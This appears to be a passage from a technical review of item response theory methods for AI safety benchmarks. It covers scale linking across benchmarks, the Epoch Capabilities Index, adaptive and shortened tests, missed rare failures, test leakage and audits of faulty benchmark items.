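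A link through shared models has its own margin of error. For example, the θ values from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89. If both sets of values have a standard deviation of 1, the gap between a language model's two values has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − 0.89)) = 0.47. The standard error of the shift m is then 0.47 / √4 = 0.23 with four shared models and 0.09 with 25. An error in m shifts the θ values of all language models tested only on the second benchmark by the same amount.

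In joint calibration, researchers put all the responses into one matrix, leave the missing cells empty and calibrate everything together, instead of converting afterwards. The likelihood is the same product as before, with factors only for the responses that exist.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | responses | none |
| Model B | none | responses |
| Model C | responses | responses |

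Model C connects the two benchmarks. Without it, we could add 10 to model B's θ and to every difficulty in benchmark 2, and no prediction would change. A program that uses priors would still return estimates, perhaps without warning. The priors would pull the two groups of language models towards the same average, so the benchmarks would be linked only by the assumption that the groups are equally safe on average.

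In practice, language models often have few or no benchmarks in common. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined Every Eval Ever, a community collection of results covering 165 language models and 36 benchmarks. They found that 59 percent of pairs of models shared no benchmark. A third model that shares a benchmark with each can still connect such a pair, but each step in a chain adds linking error.

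Overlap also matters within a benchmark. In an experiment with 93 language models and 18 capability tasks, Helm and colleagues drew a separate random sample of eight questions per task for each language model. An item response method estimated full scores from these samples with an average error of 34 percentage points, compared with 9 for the plain average of the eight responses. They attribute the item response method's poor result to the lack of a shared block of questions.

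Joint calibration uses the data more fully than separate fits, but it can hide a faulty link between the benchmarks' scales. After separate fits, an analyst can plot the shared items' difficulty estimates from one fit against those from the other and see which items fall far from the line.

### A worked comparison

Suppose two benchmarks are on one scale and all their items have a discrimination of 1. Every item in the first has a difficulty of −1, and every item in the second has a difficulty of 1. Model A passes 90 percent of the first benchmark and model B passes 60 percent of the second. When all items are alike, θ is the difficulty plus the log-odds of a pass:

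- Model A: θ = −1 + ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 1.20
- Model B: θ = 1 + ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 1.41

B ranks higher, although its average is 30 points lower. These values predict that B would pass 92 percent of the items in A's benchmark and that A would pass 55 percent of those in B's. An evaluator can check the ranking by giving each model some items from the other's benchmark.

With 100 items in each benchmark, the standard error of the gap is 0.39, nearly twice the gap itself. The gap would be statistically significant only with about 1,350 items in each.

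Even then, the ranking is fair only if both benchmarks measure the same trait. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench nearly do, but a language model's two values still typically differ by 0.47. If A's and B's benchmarks were as closely related as those two, A would have roughly a one in three chance of beating B on B's own benchmark. The ranking would be meaningless if one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal, which are opposed traits in current models.

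The link also has to be accurate. If the true difficulty of the second benchmark's items were 0.7, B's θ would fall to 1.11 and A would rank first. An evaluator can test a link by estimating it from half of the shared models and checking how well it predicts the other half's results.

### Averages when results are missing

In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) simulated what happens when different systems take different tests. Kang set each system's true ability, generated results, removed some, and compared two rankings with the true ranking. The table shows the rank correlations in four settings. The difficulty gap is the distance in b between the easiest and hardest items.

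| Simulated setting | Results present | Difficulty gap | Average score | 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

In the last three settings, a mediocre system took only easy tests and an excellent one took mainly hard tests. The mediocre drug, for example, ranked sixth of ten by average score, but its true rank was ninth.

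Kang then varied the share of missing results from 0 to 70 percent and the difficulty gap from 0.5 to 5, with ten systems and ten items. When the missing results depended on difficulty, the average's rank correlation fell to 0.24 in the most extreme condition, while the 2PL's never dropped below 0.993. When results were missing at random, the average's lowest value was 0.77. So most of the drop in the average's correlation came from systems taking tests of unequal difficulty, not from missing results alone.

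This comparison favored the 2PL because Kang generated the data from one. There was only one trait, the item parameters were the same for every system, and each item had results from at least three systems. Kang acknowledges this and does not claim that real evaluations follow the 2PL. The 0.993 therefore shows how well the method works when its assumptions hold. The failure of the average is more general, since a system that takes only easy tests will look too good under almost any assumptions. But Kang did not test a simpler correction, such as comparing each system with the others that took the same items, which might have recovered much of the loss.

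In these simulations, whether a result was missing depended on difficulty, which the 2PL estimates. But if a developer withholds a safety result because it is bad, the remaining results are better than the language model's usual behaviour, and no item response model can correct for that from those results alone.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, applies joint calibration to real data. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Whole benchmarks serve as the items, and a language model's average score on a benchmark replaces the pass or fail:

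expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which corresponds to a discrimination.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used scores for whole benchmarks because many benchmarks have no public results for individual items. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the models' responses would be the same.

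According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch sets the arbitrary zero and unit during the fit by requiring the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to multiply to 1. It then converts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them.

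Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out that a model's ECI can shift when results for other models arrive, because Epoch fits all the data together. It also acknowledges that developers may publish only their best scores. To limit this bias, Epoch runs its own evaluations and includes independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

Some outside evidence suggests that the scale is meaningful. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimates accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. A single number still hides real differences between developers, as the title of Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms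 at math* (2026) indicates.

### What a safety index would need

A safety index would first need its own pool of benchmarks. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using benchmarks from the chosen domain. The general pool had almost no suitable benchmarks for cybersecurity, so Epoch added 34 and re-estimated difficulties, slopes and capabilities together. Safety researchers would probably also have to add benchmarks and refit the model. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, a benchmark called "Safety" is among the five that follow general capability least closely.

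The ECI also requires every slope to be positive. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks would therefore need separate scales, or a joint model with several traits. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a joint model of this kind to extend the ECI to four skills.

Scores near the ceiling would cause more trouble. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Most language models score above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team, as do 19 of 77 on HarmBench. A safety index with Epoch's rule could therefore exclude the safest models, which readers would most want it to rank. Spagliardi and colleagues found no language model above 0.95 on AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench or the biology part of WMDP, but those three tests measure quite different things. The index would need harder benchmarks for each trait, enough language models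 tested on all of them, and the same judge throughout each benchmark.

### Predicting the missing scores directly

An evaluator who only wants to fill the gaps in a table of scores doesn't need a common θ. BenchPress, the method of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, converts percentage scores to log-odds, standardises them for each benchmark, and predicts a missing one as

overall level + model effect + benchmark effect + correction.

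The first three terms resemble a Rasch model for whole benchmarks. The correction gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two numbers, multiplies them in pairs and adds the products, so different benchmarks can rank the models differently. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 percentage points. On a typical benchmark, the completed table put 83.8 percent of pairs of models in the right order, and 92.1 percent of pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points.

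Helm and colleagues also use the text of the responses. Their method treats two language models as similar if they give similar responses to similar questions, even if they were never asked the same question. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the scores of the five most similar models that were tested on the benchmark. With 93 language models and half the scores missing, the average error was 10.4 points, against 10.5 for a method like BenchPress. With only ten language models, it was 12.0 points, against 13.9. That improvement could matter for safety, where few models have item-level results.

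Such predictions could help an evaluator decide which tests to run first. They are weak evidence of safety, because the model has not been tested on the prompts. Both methods rely on a model's resemblance to others, so they are likely to miss an unusual weakness, which safety tests are often meant to find. Both studies also hid existing scores at random, but Helm and colleagues note that which scores are missing in practice depends on the developer, the release date and how well people expect a model to do.

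### Do item parameters carry over?

A link through shared items works only if the items keep their parameters in the new setting. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this with 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages. They gave every version to 102 language models and fitted a separate 2PL model for each language. Between pairs of languages, the item difficulties correlated at 0.48 on average and the discriminations at only 0.10.

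Estimation error explains little of the second figure. Dhar and colleagues split the language models into two halves of 51 and fitted each half in the same language. The discriminations correlated at 0.61, which implies a reliability of about 0.76 for estimates from all 102 models. If a problem's discrimination were the same in every language, we would therefore expect correlations between languages near 0.76.

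Problem difficulty also varied considerably between languages. Dhar and colleagues linked each language's scale to the English one using the 63 problems whose difficulty ranks were most stable. On average across languages, 48 percent of the other 187 problems still differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions.

The result casts doubt on the multilingual model of Zhang and colleagues, which gives each prompt the same discrimination in all ten languages, though safety prompts may behave differently from mathematics problems. It is also a reason to prefer the Rasch model for linking, because that model carries over only difficulties.

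Discrimination estimates may also depend on the fitting method. Dhar and colleagues found that 2PL discriminations from variational inference correlated at only 0.13 with those from a method that searches for the most probable values, although both methods used the same responses. Variational inference had pushed its estimates towards zero. Spagliardi and colleagues used variational inference for all six safety benchmarks, so anyone who wants to reuse their discriminations should first re-estimate them with another method.

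Parameters also go out of date because they depend on the set of language models tested, as Spagliardi and colleagues warn. As developers train safer models, nearly all of them may refuse a prompt that once separated strict models from lax ones, and the prompt then provides little information about new models. Evaluators have to add harder items and recalibrate. If they recalibrate from scratch and set the new group's mean to zero, the scale no longer shows progress between the groups. Suppose the new models average 1.5 on the old scale, with the same spread as the old group. An older model with a θ of 1 would then drop to −0.5, even though the model had not changed.

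Keeping some old items as anchors preserves the scale, unless those items have leaked into training data. If leaks make the anchors 0.5 easier for new models and the analysis holds their difficulties fixed, every new model's θ comes out about 0.5 too high. Alternatively, an evaluator can run older open-weight models on the new items and use their known θ values to set the scale, since their weights stay the same. But the older models must be safe enough to pass some of the new items. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest capability benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them.

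### Publishing the individual responses

Methods that treat whole benchmarks as items can work from published averages, but other methods need to know which items each language model passed. Researchers who have only an average, such as 0.90, cannot estimate the difficulty or discrimination of individual items, find prompts that two benchmarks share, remove leaked items or regrade the responses with a common judge.

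*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for each item by default, wherever law and ethics allow. It introduces OpenEval, a repository with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 language models to over 160,000 items. For each response, OpenEval can record the original item, the exact input, the model's settings and the scores. Each dataset covers between 11 and 252 language models, so some still have too few to calibrate a 2PL well. In safety research, Spagliardi and colleagues and Stewart and colleagues have already relied on item-level results from HELM Safety.

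The main objections are that developers might train on published items and that a common format takes effort to maintain. The paper treats both problems as manageable and less harmful than decisions based on poorly validated scores. With safety data, responses that fail a test may also contain dangerous instructions. Evaluators could publish item identifiers, settings and pass-or-fail labels, and give only vetted researchers access to the text. The labels would be enough for calibration and linking, but regrading the responses with a different judge would require the text.

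## How far can a safety test be shortened?

An evaluator who has item parameters for a benchmark can estimate a new language model's θ from its responses to a small part of the benchmark. The evaluator can use an adaptive test, which picks each item based on the responses so far, or a fixed subset, which gives every language model the same short list of items. Both methods favour items with high information, so they depend on discrimination parameters that researchers have estimated from a few dozen or a few hundred language models.

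### An adaptive test, step by step

Spagliardi and colleagues hold the item parameters fixed throughout the test and proceed as follows:

1. Set θ to 0, the centre of the prior.
2. Calculate the information of every unused item at the current θ, and give the item with the most.
3. Score the response as a pass or a fail.
4. Re-estimate θ from all the responses so far, together with the prior.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

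An invented pool of four items shows the first two rounds:

| | a | b | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | already used |
| Item 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Item 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Item 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The test opens with item 1. If the language model passes, the estimate of θ rises to 0.52 and its standard error falls from 1 to 0.75. Item 2 is now the most informative, so it comes next. If the language model fails item 2, the estimate drops to 0.31 and the standard error to 0.63. If the language model had instead failed item 1, the estimate would have dropped to −0.52 and the easier item 3 would have come next.

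For step 4, the computer adjusts θ repeatedly by

[−θ + Σa(x − P)] / [1 + Σa²P(1 − P)].

After the model passes item 1, the first adjustment raises θ from 0 to 0.5, and the second raises it to 0.52. Spagliardi and colleagues cap each adjustment at 1 so that an odd run of responses cannot make the estimate far too high or too low.

A test can also stop at a target standard error instead of a set number of items. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried this on versions of a language model saved at successive points in training. They stopped each test once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between adjacent models on a public leaderboard. The test needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway.

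The safest language models may never reach a target standard error of 0.3. If the hardest items in the pool have a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, a language model with θ = 4 would need about 224 of them to reach it, even counting the prior's contribution.

The share of items passed means little in an adaptive test, because the test selects items that the language model has an even chance of passing, so a strict model and a lax one may both pass about half. Evaluators therefore report θ or convert it into an estimate of the full benchmark score. One way to convert it is to add the number of items passed to the sum of the predicted pass probabilities for the items not given, then divide by the number of items in the benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead fit a curve that predicts the full score from θ and the score on the short test.

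### Choosing a fixed subset

In an adaptive test, an evaluator has to wait for each response before choosing the next item. With a fixed subset, the evaluator can send all the prompts at once and compare language models prompt by prompt.

The simplest selection rule adds up each item's information over all the language models in the calibration set and keeps the items with the highest totals. This rule can waste items on language models that the chosen items already measure well. Suppose the items chosen so far give 9 units of information about model A and 1 unit about model B. One candidate item would add 1 unit for A, and another would add 0.5 units for B. This rule picks the first item, which lowers A's standard error from 0.33 to 0.32, even though the second would lower B's from 1 to 0.82. Selection by marginal information picks the second, because at each step it adds the item that most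 reduces the sum of the standard errors.

Spagliardi and colleagues also tried a version that draws evenly from four bands of difficulty, and two methods that need no item response model. Anchor Points (unrelated to the anchor items used for linking) groups items that have the same pattern of passes and failures across language models. It keeps one item from each group and weights it by the group's size. DISCO keeps the items on which language models disagree most.

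### The capability work behind these methods

Researchers first developed these methods to make capability benchmarks less expensive to run. tinyBenchmarks, published in 2024, clusters items, keeps about 100 per benchmark, and uses an item response model to estimate the full score. metabench, from 2025, selects items by how much information they provide about a model's ability and keeps an average of 143 per benchmark. Both produce fixed subsets, whereas Fluid Benchmarking, by Hofmann and colleagues, selects items adaptively for each model. Spagliardi and colleagues then applied Fluid Benchmarking to safety.

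Hofmann and colleagues calibrated the items on 102 language models and tested saved versions of six others. They measured validity by how well a language model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same capability. With ten random items, the predicted rank was off by an average of 20.0 places when they ranked by accuracy and 14.1 when they ranked by θ. Choosing the ten items adaptively reduced the error to 10.1 places. With 500 items, the three errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3 places, so the choice of method made little difference.

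In Hofmann and colleagues' study, θ beat the average score when both were computed from random items, which it failed to do in the safety study. One reason may be that Hofmann and colleagues judged the scores against a second benchmark, while the safety study used the full average of the same one. Their models also ranged from nearly untrained to fully trained, so they needed very different items. Safety evaluators usually compare finished chatbots, so an adaptive test has less reason to give each one different items.

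### Results on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues repeatedly split the language models at random, calibrated the items on one part, and ranked the ten held-out models with each method. For some of their subset sizes, the table gives the average rank correlation between each method's ranking and the full benchmark's. "Fixed" is the subset chosen by marginal information.

| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
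|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 38 of 5,694 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 68 of 11,435 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

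The study's headline saving of 99.9 percent comes from its AIR-Bench result, a correlation of 0.91 using six items. A correlation that high still allows ranking errors. The typical error is 1.2 places among ten models, and it would be about ten places among all 82 language models with AIR-Bench results. Averaging over 70 to 100 splits reduces the effect of chance in any one split, but every split draws on the same group of language models. If each item belongs to one of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories, six items leave at least 308 categories untested.

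On AIR-Bench, random selection did nearly as well as adaptive selection by 38 items. On HarmBench, it did as well from the start. On SafetyBench, the item response methods did better than random selection only in very short tests. With 19 items, they reached about 0.71 and random selection reached about 0.46. Random selection then did better as the test grew longer, and it reached 0.90 with about 556 items, fewer than any other method needed.

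The SafetyBench result probably has to do with calibration. With ten of the 29 language models held out, only 19 were left to estimate the parameters of 11,435 items. Even in the favourable case worked out earlier, the standard error of a discrimination would be about 0.60, so many of the items with the highest estimates must be there by chance. Scoring is unlikely to be the cause, because θ also reached 0.97 with random items, using the same noisy discriminations. Drawing evenly from the four difficulty bands raised the fixed subset's correlation from 0.82 to 0.91, which suggests that the chosen items were unrepresentative of the benchmark. A random sample becomes more representative as it grows, which is not necessarily true of a selection of similar items.

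Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had more language models and used priors to constrain the discrimination parameters. They built a 25-item test for each of their three factors and tried it on a held-out quarter of the language models, over 20 random splits. The figures below are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
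|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, matching the three 25-item tests would take about 44, 34 and 27 randomly chosen items. Choosing items carefully therefore helped with strictness and truthfulness but made almost no difference for contextual harm.

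On three single benchmarks, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random items. They also recovered the rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe this as a 97 to 99 percent cost reduction from the full benchmarks. Most of that reduction comes from using a short test, not from choosing its items adaptively. By the same square-root rule, 15 to 23 random items would estimate the score as accurately as the ten adaptive ones and still save at least 92 percent. With 25 items, the adaptive test's advantage shrank to between 4 and 21 percent, and by 50 items, random sampling matched or beat it on five of the eight benchmarks.

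On the composite of all eight benchmarks, adaptive selection remained more accurate than random selection up to longer test lengths. With 25 items, its error was 22 percent lower, and random selection needed about 55 items to reach the same error. However, this composite counts over-refusal in a model's favour, so it measures strictness more than safety.

### Does selection by information beat chance?

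Two studies that applied the same method to capability benchmarks seem to disagree. Zhou and colleagues used PSN-IRT, their neural-network version of the 4PL, to pick the most informative of 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They compared the resulting ranking of language models with one based on votes in two public "arenas", where people choose between chatbots' answers. Among strong models, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.90 with 1,000 chosen items, but only 0.24 with either 1,000 random items or all 41,871.

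The published correlations are consistent with a comparison of only seven strong models, which make 21 pairs. In that case, the chosen items put 20 pairs in the same order as the human votes, and the random items put 13. When Zhou and colleagues included weaker models, the correlations were 0.69 for the chosen items and 0.64 for the random items, a difference of one pair out of 45. If both comparisons used the same chosen items, those items correctly ordered only 18 of the 24 pairs that include a weak model, while the random items correctly ordered all 24. Items that separate strong models well may therefore be poor at telling strong models from weak ones.

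*Laplace-PSN-IRT* tested selection by information on 29,309 of these items. It compared the original criterion with one that averages an item's information over the uncertainty in its difficulty. The averaging matters most at extreme values of θ. At the strongest model's θ, the original criterion assigned almost no information to 88 percent of items, while the averaged one did so for 6.5 percent. The averaged criterion did better in eight of ten comparisons, but neither reliably beat random selection. With 1,000 items scored by accuracy, the original criterion reached a τ of 0.69, the averaged one 0.87 and random selection about 0.89.

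The two studies used different reference rankings. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* could not reconstruct the old arena scores, so it used the ranking by θ that the same fitted item response model estimated from the full set of items. A random sample reproduces the full set's ranking well, so it was hard to beat on this test. It does so equally well when that ranking is bad, which may have happened in the comparison with human votes. Both safety studies have the same limitation, because they used the full benchmark as their reference.

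*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding criterion, how well a few responses predict a language model's scores on tasks it has not yet taken. In a study of 65 language models, a multidimensional item response model used responses to 16 adaptively chosen items to predict scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. All the tasks measured capabilities, which tend to rise together, so predicting over-refusal or truthfulness from responses to a few harmful requests is likely to be harder.

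### Testing an agent as it changes

Developers often want to track one system through many updates. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied a company's data-analysis agent, a language model with tools for finding and analysing data. The agent has tens of thousands of monthly users, and its benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. They calibrated the items on 287 runs from the first 28 days and tested each short method on 287 runs from the next 24 days, while developers kept changing the agent's models, prompts and tools.

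| Questions run | Random | Fixed, spread over difficulty | Adaptive, Rasch | Adaptive, multidimensional 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 | 3.90 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |

The figures are average errors in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points. When the test was short, the Rasch version of the adaptive test did worse than random sampling. She and Lin say the multidimensional version did better because it models several traits, which let it choose questions about abilities that earlier questions had covered poorly. An adaptive test built on too simple an item response model can therefore be less accurate than random sampling.

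She and Lin nevertheless deployed the fixed subset, which takes one question from each of many narrow bands of difficulty. Its questions can be run in parallel, and every version of the agent gets the same ones. The subset also stayed accurate over time. With 200 questions, a subset calibrated on 14 runs from a single day had an error of 1.41 points, compared with 1.40 for one calibrated on four weeks of data. On 299 runs of five other agent families, without recalibration, the error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random questions.

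The agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day, so this stability may not carry over to a chatbot whose safety training has just changed. She and Lin advise recalibrating after major changes and running the full benchmark periodically. They did not measure how often a short test misses a regression (a question that an earlier version passed and a later one fails), which is probably what a safety team most needs to know.

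They also tested skipping questions whose result had been stable for a week and reusing the old result. When this left only 20 percent of questions to run, the rankings still correlated at 0.90 with those from the full test, but the pass rates were off by 7.4 points. This shortcut would be dangerous in safety testing because it relies on the chatbot continuing to refuse requests it has always refused.

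### When selection pays

The benefit of choosing items depends on how much better the best items are than the average one. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, all with difficulties that match the language model's ability. Forty have a discrimination of 3 and the rest have 0.75, which gives a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.69. Each of the forty provides 2.25 units of information, while a randomly drawn item provides 0.35 on average, so ten of the best items provide as much information as 64 random ones. Once all forty have been used, each further item adds only 0.14 units. A test of 100 chosen items therefore provides as much information as 280 random ones, and the advantage falls from more than sixfold to less than threefold. Spagliardi and colleagues give the same explanation for why random selection catches up on AIR-Bench, which has few highly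 discriminating items.

They suggest using the coefficient of variation to predict whether selection will help. This works for most of their benchmarks, but SimpleSafetyTests gains a lot from selection despite having the lowest coefficient, 0.46, while HarmBench gains nothing at 0.61. SimpleSafetyTests may be an exception because the coefficient ignores difficulty. Most of its items are so easy that nearly every language model passes them, so a method that avoids them has an advantage even if all items discriminate equally. Estimation error also inflates the coefficient, so a benchmark calibrated on very few language models can look better suited to selection than it is.

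Shortening a test saves little money if the full test is already cheap. Running both SafetyBench and WMDP cost Spagliardi and colleagues less than $4 per language model. Selecting items is more worthwhile when each item needs a human judge or a long run by an agent. The number of items can also be a misleading measure of cost, since Krumdick and colleagues found that some items cost 60 times as much as others. When they selected items by information divided by expected length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the tokens needed for an error of 7 points fell from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the cheapest items regardless of information did not work.

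### Rare failures

Both safety studies discarded items on which every language model did the same. Spagliardi and colleagues excluded items with a variance of 0.01 or less from their fixed subsets. With at most 82 models, a single differing response puts an item above that threshold, so the rule removes exactly the unanimous items. Discarding them makes sense for ranking the models in the study, but they include requests that every existing model refuses, and these may well be the most dangerous ones. If a new chatbot helps a user grow a pathogen when all its predecessors refused, that one response may matter more than the chatbot's rank.

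Even if items that every earlier model passed stay in the pool, an adaptive test will never select them, because their estimated difficulty is very low and their expected information is therefore close to zero. This calculation assumes that the new language model resembles the earlier ones, which a safety test should check.

Any short test is also likely to miss rare failures, however its items are chosen. If a language model fails 1 percent of items, the probability that n random items include at least one failure is

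1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If a language model fails 1 percent of items, a random sample of 10 items has a 10 percent chance of including at least one failure. The chance is 22 percent with 25 items, and reaching 95 percent takes 299. If a model passes all 25 randomly chosen items, its failure rate could still be as high as 11 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. An adaptive test may find common weaknesses sooner than random sampling because it selects items that similar models often fail, but it is less likely to find a weakness peculiar to one model.

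Such a test can still rank language models well, because their order depends mostly on failures that many of them share. The errors and rank correlations in the two safety studies are therefore almost no use for estimating how many serious failures the short tests missed. Researchers could measure this with the data they already have, by listing which of the most severe prompts each held-out model failed and counting how often the short test included at least one of those prompts.

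One remedy is to give every language model a required set of the gravest requests, even those that do little to distinguish between models, and use the short test only for ranking. Another is to add a fresh random sample of items each time. A developer who runs the same 25 items on 12 successive versions of a chatbot never tests the others. With 25 new items each time, the 12 runs cover 300 items, and a 1 percent failure rate that persists across versions has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure.

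### Leaked items and newer models

A short public test is also easier to train on. Suppose a chatbot fails 80 of a benchmark's 400 items, and five of those failures are in a 25-item subset. A developer who corrects those five responses raises the subset score from 80 to 100 percent, but the full score only from 80 to 81.25 percent. This can happen unintentionally if published items end up in training data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues release their short tests publicly, which lets others check and reuse them but also makes them available for training.

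An adaptive test spreads its questions more widely, but every test still begins with the same item, because it starts at θ = 0, and items with high discriminations come up often. Anyone with the published parameters can work out the likely sequence. Evaluators can make this harder by choosing at random among the ten most informative items at each step, which slightly reduces precision, or by keeping part of the pool private.

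New language models may also fall outside the range in which the items were calibrated. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items which no calibration model passed all get the same maximum difficulty. When a better model starts to pass some of those items, the item response model cannot distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones. A safety test can also run out of hard items when a new chatbot refuses nearly everything in the pool. With 25 items of difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, a language model at θ = 4 would have a standard error of about 0.68 even with the prior included, and the prior would pull its estimate down towards the older models. Recalibrating keeps a short test up to date, but it requires running the full benchmark on a new set of language models, which reduces the saving.

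## Can response patterns reveal faulty prompts and misleading scores?

Short tests favour the items with the highest discriminations, but items with very low or negative discriminations are also worth checking, because the prompt or its scoring rule may be faulty. Similarly, if a language model fails items it was expected to pass and passes items it was expected to fail, its score may not describe how it normally behaves.

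### Items that safer models fail more often

In the 2PL, an item with a = −1 and b = 0 has a pass probability of 0.88 at θ = −2 and 0.12 at θ = 2. Safer language models fail it more often, which shouldn't happen if a pass is evidence of safety.

An item can have negative discrimination for several reasons. In a multiple-choice test, the answer key may be wrong, so models that answer correctly are marked wrong. A judge that looks for stock refusal phrases may fail a careful chatbot that declines in its own words and pass a cruder one that recites the phrase. A prompt may also have two readings. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AIR-Bench prompt that asks, in heavy slang, for a graphic-novel character, a scheming South Asian "bird" (woman) who runs a technology company. The prompt tests whether a model will write a negative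 stereotype, but models that take "bird" literally write about actual birds and score better. Or the item may be sound but measure a second trait, as over-refusal prompts do in a pool of harmful requests. Discrimination is negative in all these cases, so someone has to read the prompt and some responses to identify the cause.

The sign of a also depends on the rest of the pool. Reversing the sign of every θ, a and b leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a negative a only means that an item runs opposite to most of the others. In an earlier version of their paper, Truong and colleagues simulated 100 language models and 200 questions, with discriminations spread evenly between −1 and 1. The 2PL found the negative items, but statistics based on an item's agreement with the others did no better than chance, because about half the items pointed each way and there was no majority to compare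 against. Even with the 2PL, the responses can't determine which half is faulty.

Some item response models hide this signal. Spagliardi and colleagues, like Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, used log-normal priors for discrimination, which rule out negative values, so a reversed item looks uninformative. It hardly affects θ, but it still counts fully toward the average score, and its fault goes unnoticed. A simple precaution is to correlate each item with the total score on the remaining items before fitting a model.

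### Two audits of benchmark items

Truong and colleagues based their audit on a mathematical result. If the pass probabilities of two items both rise with θ and local independence holds, they can't be negatively correlated across language models. Items that correlate negatively with many others must therefore violate an assumption, unless the correlations are due to chance. In each of nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues calculated every item's average correlation with the others and gave the 50 most suspicious items to reviewers, including two doctors for the medical tests. The highest share of these items that reviewers confirmed as faulty in any benchmark was 84 percent.

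That figure should be compared with what a reviewer would find by picking questions at random. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, about 30 percent of the first 100 questions were invalid by the same broad definition, mostly because the automatic grader rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. Repairs can still change rankings substantially, as when an earlier revision of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second highest.

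AIR-Bench was the only safety benchmark of the nine, and one of its original authors reviewed it. Some prompts had gone through so many changes of dialect that answering them no longer had much to do with safety, and others were cut off. One prompt asked how a family restaurant in Mumbai could start keeping digital accounts. Any response that recommended consulting a professional passed, whatever else it contained.

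The AIR-Bench audit used 41 language models, but Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten developers. With 41 models, an item whose true discrimination is 0.5 gets a negative estimate about 7 percent of the time, even if every θ is known and the item's difficulty is well matched to the group. If all 5,693 items were like this, about 400 would look reversed despite being sound. With 80 models, that rate would fall to about 2 percent.

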